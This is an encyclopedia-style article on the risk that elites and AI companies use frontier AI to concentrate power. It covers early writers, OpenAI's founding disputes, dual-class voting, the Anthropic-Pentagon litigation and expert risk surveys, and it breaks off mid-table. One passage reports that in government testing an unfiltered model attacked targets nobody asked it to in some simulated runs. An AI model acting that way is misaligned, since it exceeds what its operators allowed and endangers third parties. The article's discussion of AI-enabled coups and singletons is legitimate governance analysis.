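# Control of AI by elites and interest groups

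## What the concern is and where it came from

Control of AI by elites and interest groups is a subject within AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions under which people build and use artificial intelligence. The worry is that the people who control advanced AI will use it for their private goals and treat their technological lead as a right to decide for everyone else. This differs from the more familiar fear that AI systems will escape human control, because here the systems work as their controllers intend, and the trouble comes from who those people are and what they want.

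The concern is that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, will concentrate power in fewer hands. Whether it will is an open question. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) argues that AI is likely to shift the balance of power, because more capable systems give more influence to whoever has access to them. The survey does not settle whether this shift would make societies more or less equal, since AI might also speed up economic growth and reduce poverty. People who worry about elite control expect societies to become less equal.

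### Three separate claims

The concern combines three claims: that a few people will control frontier AI, that they will use it for private goals, and that they will think their lead entitles them to decide for others. People tend to treat these as one claim, but each can be true while the others are false.

A company could own the world's only frontier AI system and have directors who sincerely want to spread its benefits. They might sell access at cost and publish what they learn. Control would be about as narrow as possible, even though nobody in the company pursued a private goal or claimed a right to rule. The arrangement would last only as long as the directors' good intentions, because nobody outside the company could hold them to it.

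Suppose a firm designs its chatbot to secretly steer customers towards products in which the firm has a stake, while a dozen rivals offer chatbots that are just as good. The firm is pursuing a private aim and doing some harm, but customers who find out can leave.

Entitlement can also occur on its own. A researcher with one good system among many may sincerely believe that the ablest people should govern and that good AI work proves ability. He wants no money and controls very little, but he thinks the public would be better off if people like him had the larger say. He is not selfish, so a warning against selfishness would not apply to him.

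Each claim needs different evidence. Facts about ownership and hardware bear on the claim about control, conduct bears on the claim about private use, and people's beliefs about themselves bear on the claim about entitlement. Evidence that three companies lead the field does not show that they abuse their position, nor does evidence that AI executives are decent people weaken the claim about control. The claims still reinforce one another, because control lets people pursue selfish aims on a larger scale and a sense of entitlement gives them a reason never to give up that control.

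### Power, elites and private goals

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt this to AI, defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Under either definition, power comes in degrees, and a person can hold it without using it, as a well-meaning monopolist does.

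Concentration of power is then a state in which few people can secure the outcomes they want over the resistance of everyone else. A very rich company that still loses court cases and has to obey new laws has not reached that state. Stead and Hobbs set stricter conditions for what they call extreme concentration: AI must enable a small group to acquire the power, the group must use it to disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A monopoly that rivals break up after five years fails the last condition.

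Here, an elite is a small set of people, such as heads of state or the chief executives of AI companies, who have far more say over decisions than others through wealth, office or control of a technology. An interest group is an organised group that presses for decisions favouring its own members or cause. Trade unions and patients' associations are legitimate examples. However, Clarke and Whittlestone note that technology interest groups often lobby to keep the subsidies, tax loopholes and trade protections that benefit them, which makes new policy slow and difficult. Unlike members of an elite, who already hold power, an interest group usually has to persuade someone who does.

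A private goal is an aim that benefits those who hold it and that the people affected have not agreed to. Selling a useful AI service at a profit is not a private goal in this sense, because customers have agreed to the trade. Secretly training the AI system to slant answers about regulation in the company's favour is one, because users have not agreed to it. How much users consent to when they accept long terms of service that they never read is debatable.

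### Why obedient AI does not remove the danger

Much technical research on AI safety concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. One version of the goal is operator alignment, which means that the system reliably does whatever its controller intends. The difficulty is that such a system would also carry out harmful intentions.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, put the point into mathematics. The AI system that Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed would learn how much each person values each possible outcome and then choose the actions that lead to the highest combined value. Write *u(d)* for the value that a person *d* places on an outcome, and *c(d)* for the weight that the system gives to that person. In simplified form, the system tries to maximise

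U = Σ c(d) · u(d), summed over every person *d* in a set D, with weights that add up to 1.

In Hibbard's preferred version, D contains every human being and all the weights are equal, with an adjustment that makes gains to the least satisfied people count for more. But a private owner could restrict D to the company's shareholders and weight each person by the shares they hold. In the extreme case, D contains only one person and the system serves that person alone.

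The hard engineering is much the same in all these cases. The system must model the world, learn what people value and act on it without going wrong. The differences are whose values count and how much weight each person gets. A complete technical solution would therefore work as well for one owner as for eight billion people, and Hibbard expected one to be found. He wrote that the greatest risks of AI "are political rather than technical". He also thought that a system with a single owner would have a reason to watch everyone else, because knowing more about other people could help it serve its owner better.

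Obedience may even increase the danger. An AI system that misreads orders or pursues its own aims is risky for anyone who wants to dominate others, because it may fail at a critical moment or turn on its user. A reliable system removes that deterrent, along with the need for human helpers, who can refuse. Hibbard warned that military AI could let a small group rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers, an idea that later writers developed into the study of AI-enabled coups. Stead and Hobbs extend the reasoning to the officials and generals that heads of state have always relied on, and to the boards and senior managers that company leaders rely on.

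Hibbard himself raised a fair objection to this argument, which is that an AI system that acts on the values of all human beings would be unlikely to stage a coup for a ruling elite. Alignment with everyone would therefore help a great deal, and only alignment with the operator leaves the problem unchanged. But the person who already controls the system is the one who must choose the wider design. None of this counts against alignment research as such. A democratic government would also need AI that follows instructions, and a powerful system that follows nobody's instructions would be dangerous to everyone.

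### Early statements of the worry

The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. In December 1948 Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed a book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener for the Paris newspaper *Le Monde*. The book was about cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect data on production, markets and opinion and work out the most favourable decision. It would make the state the best-informed player in every political "game", able to offer everyone else a choice between ruin and planned cooperation. He thought the rules of human affairs were too unstable for the scheme to work soon. He could see only two conditions that might steady them: a mass of people ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit, or enough goodwill to hand decisions to a few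 players with arbitrary privileges.

Wiener answered in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). In the revised edition, he wrote that the real danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use such machines to tighten their hold on everyone else. He thought the machine was far too crude to take over by itself. He added that political leaders might get the same result without any machine, through political techniques just as indifferent to human possibility. He thought people had been safe so far because machines could not yet take account of the huge range of ways in which human situations can turn out. He was describing the computers of his day, and this protection ends once machines can do so.

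More than sixty years later Hibbard drew the same contrast. In a book first released in 2014, he wrote that films show AI at war with humanity, but that AI is more likely to help "a small group of humans to gain power over the rest of us". He gave no probabilities. He argued that whoever holds such systems would be tempted by the chance to gain knowledge and wealth on a scale that nobody has had before, and that good intentions are a weak defence when the capability is there. He gave the example of robot soldiers. Leaders may not intend a military coup, but others still have to treat an army that could carry one out for them as a threat.

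The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the discussion much of its vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The holder could use it to form what Bostrom had earlier named a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can permanently prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a world democracy, and it might solve coordination problems that competing states cannot. But it could also be a stable, repressive world regime, which Bostrom counted among the existential risks, those that could permanently ruin humanity's future. His answer was the common good principle, which binds only those who accept it. It holds that people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, only for the benefit of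 all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

### The founders of OpenAI and the "AGI dictatorship"

Within a few years, the people building AI were accusing one another of wanting this kind of control. In May 2015 the investor Sam Altman wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's posts. That December they and several others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory. In 2016 Musk complained about the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed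 in emails from 2016*.

In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI said it wanted the benefits of AI to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" and its own work to be free of any need for financial return. But computing hardware was expensive, and by the summer of 2017 the founders had agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars. They then began to argue about who would run it. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive. OpenAI wrote this account as a party to the lawsuit, so its framing deserves some caution, but the emails and messages it reproduces date from the time. One message, dated 4 September 2017, describes Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" on holding between 50 and 60 per cent of the equity.

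On 20 September, the date given in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman about control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as Futurism quotes the message, and that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He and Greg Brockman, another co-founder who signed the email, also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgements, and asked how AGI connected to his political goals, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. OpenAI rejected Musk's terms, and he resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

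The people who feared that someone else would gain a decisive lead were also trying to gain one themselves. Ten weeks before the September email, Sutskever had sent a list of what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI, and one item was "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". They may well have meant to use such a lead better than their rivals would, but their rivals could have claimed the same, and nobody outside the small group had a say in the matter.

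In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The promise is unusual for a company document and shows that OpenAI took the concern seriously. But "unduly" implies that some concentration is acceptable, and the passage sets no test for how much. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) provided that the new company would publish the Charter. Six months later OpenAI issued five principles and warned that superintelligence could concentrate power in a small group of companies. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization*, a report from a cryptocurrency news site, describes the principles as a replacement for the Charter, which seems inconsistent with the memorandum.

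### How experts rank the concern

The worry has spread beyond a few writers and founders. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, see the others' answers and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. University staff were the largest group, and nine participants worked at frontier AI companies.

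For each risk in their own field, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a loss of over 100 billion dollars, or "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The five risks with the highest average severity, if companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks, were these:

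| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean estimated chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

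Power centralisation came fourth, but only 0.02 points separate it from the top and the intervals overlap heavily, so the exact rank means little. Its place in the leading group is better supported. When Saeri and colleagues separately asked the whole panel, whatever their field, to name the three risks that worried them most, power centralisation came second with 23.5 per cent, behind weapons and cyberattacks with 26.8 per cent.

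Assuming that companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation to 11 per cent. Power centralisation was one of only five risks to stay above 10 per cent. One participant called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", since the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. Consistent with the argument about obedient AI, Saeri and colleagues attribute the persistence to market structure and the way gains are distributed, which safeguards inside an AI model cannot change.

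The percentages may not be reliable. Only 80 of the 272 participants claimed expertise in power centralisation, and the severity ratings come from people with that expertise, who may be more worried about the subject than most. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters, and earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. They also disagreed widely about this risk, which has no historical base rate to use as a starting point. The category, "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", is also broad, so an expert who expected a few enormously rich AI companies and a wider wealth gap could have scored it highly without expecting anyone to rule.

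## Who decides what the most capable AI systems are used for

A rich AI company can rule people only if someone can give its best systems orders that others cannot block. That person needs chips and data centres, money to pay for them, the legal right to direct the company, staff who will carry out the orders, and a government that does not intervene. At the end of 2026, a few people or organisations control each of these, but they are mostly different for each one, and any of them can refuse to cooperate with the others.

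### Chips, data centres and capital

The tightest bottleneck in AI development is the supply of extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes them. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers buy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply well over half of the world's rented computing.

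A company that owns a bottleneck in the AI supply chain can help decide who builds frontier AI, but it has little say over what customers do with the chips afterwards. Governments can also limit whom it supplies. ASML has never delivered an extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking machine to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence.

Data-centre owners are closer to the daily use of AI systems, since they could cut off a developer's computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has committed to buy roughly 800 billion dollars of computing power, about six times the 131 billion it had in hand. Anthropic depends heavily on its suppliers, though a supplier that has built data centres for one huge customer also needs that customer to survive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is less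 exposed to suppliers because it designs its own AI chips, owns data centres and develops the Gemini models.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised 81.3 billion dollars, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The offer price valued the company at about 1.5 trillion dollars. The new shareholders cannot outvote the founders even if they all vote the same way, although capital on this scale usually buys control.

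### How a minority outvotes everyone else

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder keeps 10 that carry ten votes each, and the public buys 90 that carry one vote each. The founder then has 100 votes against 90, or 52.6 per cent of the votes with 10 per cent of the company. In general, an owner whose shares carry *k* votes each, against one vote for everyone else's, has a majority once their fraction of the company, *f*, satisfies

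k · f > 1 − f, which means f > 1 / (k + 1).

With ten votes per share, the threshold for control is one eleventh, or about 9.1 per cent. The founder in the example is only just above it. If they sell one share and it becomes an ordinary share, they have 90 votes against 91 and lose control.

Alphabet and Meta each have a class of shares that carry ten votes apiece. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, held about 13 per cent of its shares but about 61 per cent of the votes. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held slightly more than half the votes, so neither founder can win a contested vote alone.

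Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, describes a single "Class F" share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds this share, which carries no right to profits. Because the percentage is fixed, issuing more shares does not dilute it, whereas a founder whose shares carry ten votes each can eventually lose their majority.

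The founders decide by majority how to cast that vote, so any four of the seven control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The founders' holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, including some stock options. These are worth about 141 billion dollars at the offer price and make up roughly a tenth of the company. Any four founders own only about a twentieth. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge weakens the suspicion that they want control for the money, but it doesn't change who has control.

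### Who can dismiss the chief executive

Votes matter mainly because they choose directors, and directors hire and fire the chief executive. Anthropic splits this power between its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and removes a majority of the board, and its founders, whose share dominates the election of the rest. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who are supposed to weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'. The trust cannot fire the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly. It would have to act through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

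The trust's independence in a real conflict is uncertain. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left. Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from some of its rules on independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

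OpenAI has no founder with a controlling vote. Since its restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of its profit-making company. The foundation held only about 26 per cent of the equity at the time of the restructuring, while Microsoft held about 27 per cent but had no such power. The foundation was a weak check on the company's directors when the arrangement began, because almost the same people sat on both boards, including the chief executive, Sam Altman.

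xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. The Straits Times contrasts SpaceX's recent listing, which concentrated power with Musk, with Anthropic's plan to spread it among seven people.

| Company | Who has the strongest formal hold | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The company's directors, whom the foundation appoints |
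| Anthropic | Seven co-founders on general votes; the trust on most board seats | The board, most of whose members the trust elects |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | The board, which the two founders can elect |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board in form, but Zuckerberg can replace its members |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | The board in form, though Musk's hold makes it unlikely against his will |

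At Meta, and probably at SpaceX, the chief executive can decide who sits on the board that is meant to supervise him. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is in a weaker position because he did not found the company and does not hold the decisive votes.

### When OpenAI's board used its power

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole organisation, and investors had no vote. On 17 November four of the six directors used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. They gave the public almost no detail. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chair, resigned the same day.

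OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but its decision lasted five days. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

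OpenAI's staff had their own reasons to want Altman back. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the crisis over his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Some may also have thought the board was wrong. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI found a breakdown of trust and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Whoever was right, the board had the power to dismiss him but could not keep him out once the workforce and the main supplier of computing power took his side. Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty, though they have not yet been in an open clash of this kind.

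After the board's attempt to remove Altman failed, Musk sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had broken its founding promise by building a business for private gain. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the 2025 restructuring, and award damages that news reports put at $134 billion to $150 billion. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company under his own control. The founders' 2017 emails support this claim.

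On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland rejected Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI after less than two hours, finding that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict form shows that the jurors did not decide whether anyone had misused the charity, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

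The result of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard it is for an outsider to enforce a promise made to "humanity", because a court needs someone with a valid claim who sues in time. It is not a finding that OpenAI kept its promise. Musk was poorly suited to represent the public because he was a former donor who had become a direct competitor. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, were better placed, and California's used that position to extract written commitments from OpenAI before the restructuring.

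### The people who can run the strongest models

Below the board, a small group of engineers and managers trains the models, decides what they will refuse and grants access to versions that nobody outside the company can use. No company publishes a full count of these people. Outsiders can observe how much a developer withholds from the public, and in 2026 two of the leading developers withheld a good deal.

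Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Defenders and attackers can both use this ability, so releasing the model to everyone at once could help criminals exploit weaknesses before the owners of vulnerable systems had time to repair them. In the system card for a later version, Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

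OpenAI gave similar reasons for GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it announced that this was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk on its own scale. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has the full capabilities. Independent testing also supports the safety case. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs the model attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack, according to The Next Web (September 2026).

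These are serious reasons, and a developer would be reckless to ignore them. But the developer also judges the danger, picks the approved users and keeps the unrestricted model for itself. A restriction that protects the public therefore also widens the gap between what the company and everyone else can do. The gap matters most if a company can use its unreleased models to build better ones, which is part of the question of how a small group might take power outright. Governments have noticed this gap too. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Mythos "a separate national security moment", even though his department was trying to stop using Anthropic's products.

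### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (now officially called the Department of War) is the clearest test so far of whether a company or a government decides how the military uses a frontier model. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the later court opinion, gives the dates of what followed. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and on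 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

The government normally reserves that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The label can stop military contractors from using a company's product in their work for the department, so its effects go well beyond those of a cancelled contract. Anthropic estimates its losses in the billions of dollars, but no court has assessed that figure.

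The department's case is about reliability. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). If a model refused during active operations, soldiers could die. A democratic argument also supports the department. Voters elected the government and can remove it, but they did not elect Amodei, and a contractor that decides which lawful missions may go ahead holds a kind of veto over public policy.

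Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael put the complaint more broadly in a television interview on 20 November. He said that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management, and that most of the department's suppliers are in the weapons business. His account goes further than the two prohibitions the court described. A ban on all weapons work would make Claude nearly useless to a defence contractor, but a ban on fully autonomous killing would not.

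Anthropic answers that it was willing to sell, and that the government punished it for declining one contract term and criticising the policy in public. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served presidents of both parties, supported its appeal. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their objection: "The designation decision came first, with rationales supplied after the fact". Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he made the formal finding. The officials also warned that developers will stop building safeguards if the department can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes.

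Two courts then reached opposite results, because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August as unlawful retaliation for protected speech. As Popular AI (2026) stresses in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but not to turn a contract dispute into a campaign against the company. In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

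The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and Lin found no hostile motive. The law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority held that the department did not need to show malice, but the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that it did.

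The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough to uphold the designation that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The same is true of every developer of a closed model. If the ruling stands, any company that trains a model to refuse some uses could in principle count as a risk to a department that wants those uses.

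Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It complained that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the court had not announced a decision.

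So far neither side has got what it wanted. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions but lost its military business as a result. The government could exclude the company but did not obtain a Claude without limits, and it kept using the model to support operations in the Iran war after the talks broke down. The government's strongest leverage may be that it can buy from another developer. If so, a developer's refusal affects who supplies the military more than what the military does.

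### How long a lead lasts

In an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making such decisions, and gave this as a reason for regulation. A year later his company went public with a structure that lets four people carry a shareholder vote. Someone who shares his discomfort could still defend the structure out of fear of what hostile investors might do with powerful AI, but it does not reduce the concentration that worried him.

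No company has stayed ahead for long, which is the best evidence against the fear that a single one will dominate. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent six weeks later, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. On Artificial Analysis's broader index, Astra shared first place with Claude Fable 5.1 in early September, and Claude Opus 5.5 had passed both by the end of the month. On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to speed up its own development.

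A customer who dislikes one developer's terms can therefore usually find a model nearly as good elsewhere. This limits what any one company can impose, but it limits the companies less as a group. The lead in these rankings passed between two companies, and public rankings give little information about models that developers keep private. Competition also pushes each developer to move faster than it might choose to alone. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry slows down too.

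## How a technological lead becomes a claim to decide for others

The owner of a frontier model can decide how people use it, but owning it does not mean the owner should decide. Anyone who thinks it does has a sense of entitlement, the belief that success or ability gives a person a right to more goods or more say than others.

AI developers hardly ever say outright that their technological lead entitles them to decide for others. They usually suggest it through one of four arguments: that they have earned control (desert), that they understand the technology best (expertise), that someone worse will take over if they hold back (necessity), or that history is moving in their direction (destiny). Only necessity might justify holding a lead at all, and it does not justify deciding alone.

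### Railways, steel and the right to rule

Europeans once drew the same inference from their machines, as the historian Michael Adas described in *Machines as the Measure of Men* (1989), a study of how Europeans judged the peoples of India, China and sub-Saharan Africa. In a 2013 interview accompanying Empire Studies' review of the book, Adas said that Europeans were often in awe of Asian and African cities and farming until well into the eighteenth century. Industrial machinery changed this view. When railways reached India in the 1850s, many European observers saw them as the key symbol of a superiority that was "material as well as moral".

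The argument goes wrong at the word "moral". A working locomotive shows that its builders understand steam and steel, but not that they should govern Bengal. Adas does not deny that the European lead was real, but he argues that pride in it helped to justify conquest and led Europeans to undervalue what others had contributed, including some of the mathematics, ship designs and navigational instruments they had used to sail overseas.

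Japan adopted Western machinery so quickly that racial theorists could not place it in their hierarchies. Theodore Roosevelt mused that the Japanese might best count as "white"Asians, which kept the idea that a people's machines are a measure of its worth. Still, Adas's history is better evidence that technology was used to justify the conquests than that it caused them. European states also wanted land and trade, and they had justified empire on religious grounds before they had railways.

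In *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy*, the Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz (2024) finds similar thinking among American industrialists of the Gilded Age, which he dates from 1870 to 1914. Between 1895 and 1904, more than 2,000 US firms merged into 157 conglomerates. Kurz writes that the men who built these monopolies drew on social Darwinism, the theory that the fittest people and firms win a natural contest and that they should win it. John D. Rockefeller called monopolisation "the law of God".

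Andrew Carnegie made his fortune in steel and gave most of it away, but he thought that he should decide what it was for. In his essay *Wealth* (1889), he described the rich man as a trustee for his poorer neighbours, "doing for them better than they would or could do for themselves".

Kurz's new book, *Private Power and Democracy's Decline* (2026), applies the comparison to the present. He argues that technology creates lasting monopoly power, which then becomes political inequality, as summarised in Boise State Public Radio's *Private Power and the Decline Of Democracy* (2026). By his measure, monopoly profits reached 31 per cent of corporate income in the first Gilded Age and have reached about 25 per cent in the second, which he dates from 1981. According to El HuffPost's *Un economista de Stanford, sobre las tecnológicas, la concentración de poder*, he also thinks that today's technology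 leaders, like Carnegie and Rockefeller before them, see their success as proof that they belong to a natural elite.

Data support the economic half of the comparison, although estimates of monopoly profit depend heavily on how one values a firm's capital. The half about beliefs relies on the writings of a few famous men. The economist Paul Krugman sees a difference between the two periods, complaining in *Will our Hyper-Gilded Age Usher in Genuine Populism?* that many of today's richest people give little to charity. That may be a fair complaint, but Carnegie's example suggests that generosity and entitlement can go together.

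### Desert: "we built it"

Developers who argue from desert say that they made the system by their own talent and effort, and that people who make something deserve to control it. Because controlling an AI system includes deciding what it does to everyone else, they conclude that they should make those decisions.

AI companies have a substantial claim under the first premise, since their staff solved hard problems and their investors took large risks. But they trained their models on text that millions of other people wrote and built on decades of publicly funded research. If effort creates a claim to control, those people have a share in it too.

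The argument would fail even if one company had done everything itself. Desert can support a claim to a reward, such as profit or fame, but not to authority over other people. A woman who builds a bridge with her own money may deserve the tolls, but building it does not give her the right to choose the town's mayor. Robert Nozick, the philosopher who gave the best-known modern defence of strong property rights, accepted this limit. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he pointed out that a knife's owner may leave it where he likes, but not in another person's chest.

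### What people do with money they have earned

A bad argument can still persuade the people it favours. Economists have used the dictator game to test how earning an advantage changes people's behaviour. In the game, one person, the "dictator", divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Dictators are usually fairly generous, giving away 28 per cent on average across 616 experimental treatments, according to a meta-analysis summarised in *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*.

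Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, had people earn money before dividing it, with the amount determined by their results on a 17-question exam. When not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, 95 per cent of those dividing the money gave nothing.

Part of that selfishness came from the anonymity. *Neural correlates of economic game playing* compares the result with two earlier experiments in which dictators did not have to earn the money. In an ordinary game, 21 per cent of them kept everything, and in an anonymous game 64 per cent did. Anonymity was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points, and earning the money with a further 31. The figures come from separate groups of people, so they only roughly indicate the size of each effect.

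In *Yours, Mine, and Ours*, Oxoby and Spraggon (2004) compared three versions of the game in one experiment with 168 pairs of Canadian students. In the first version, the sum was random. In the second, the dictator earned it by answering 20 questions from graduate admissions tests. In the third, the recipient earned it the same way, but the dictator still divided it. The table gives the share of dictators who gave nothing.

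| Who earned the money | $10 to divide | $20 to divide | $40 to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
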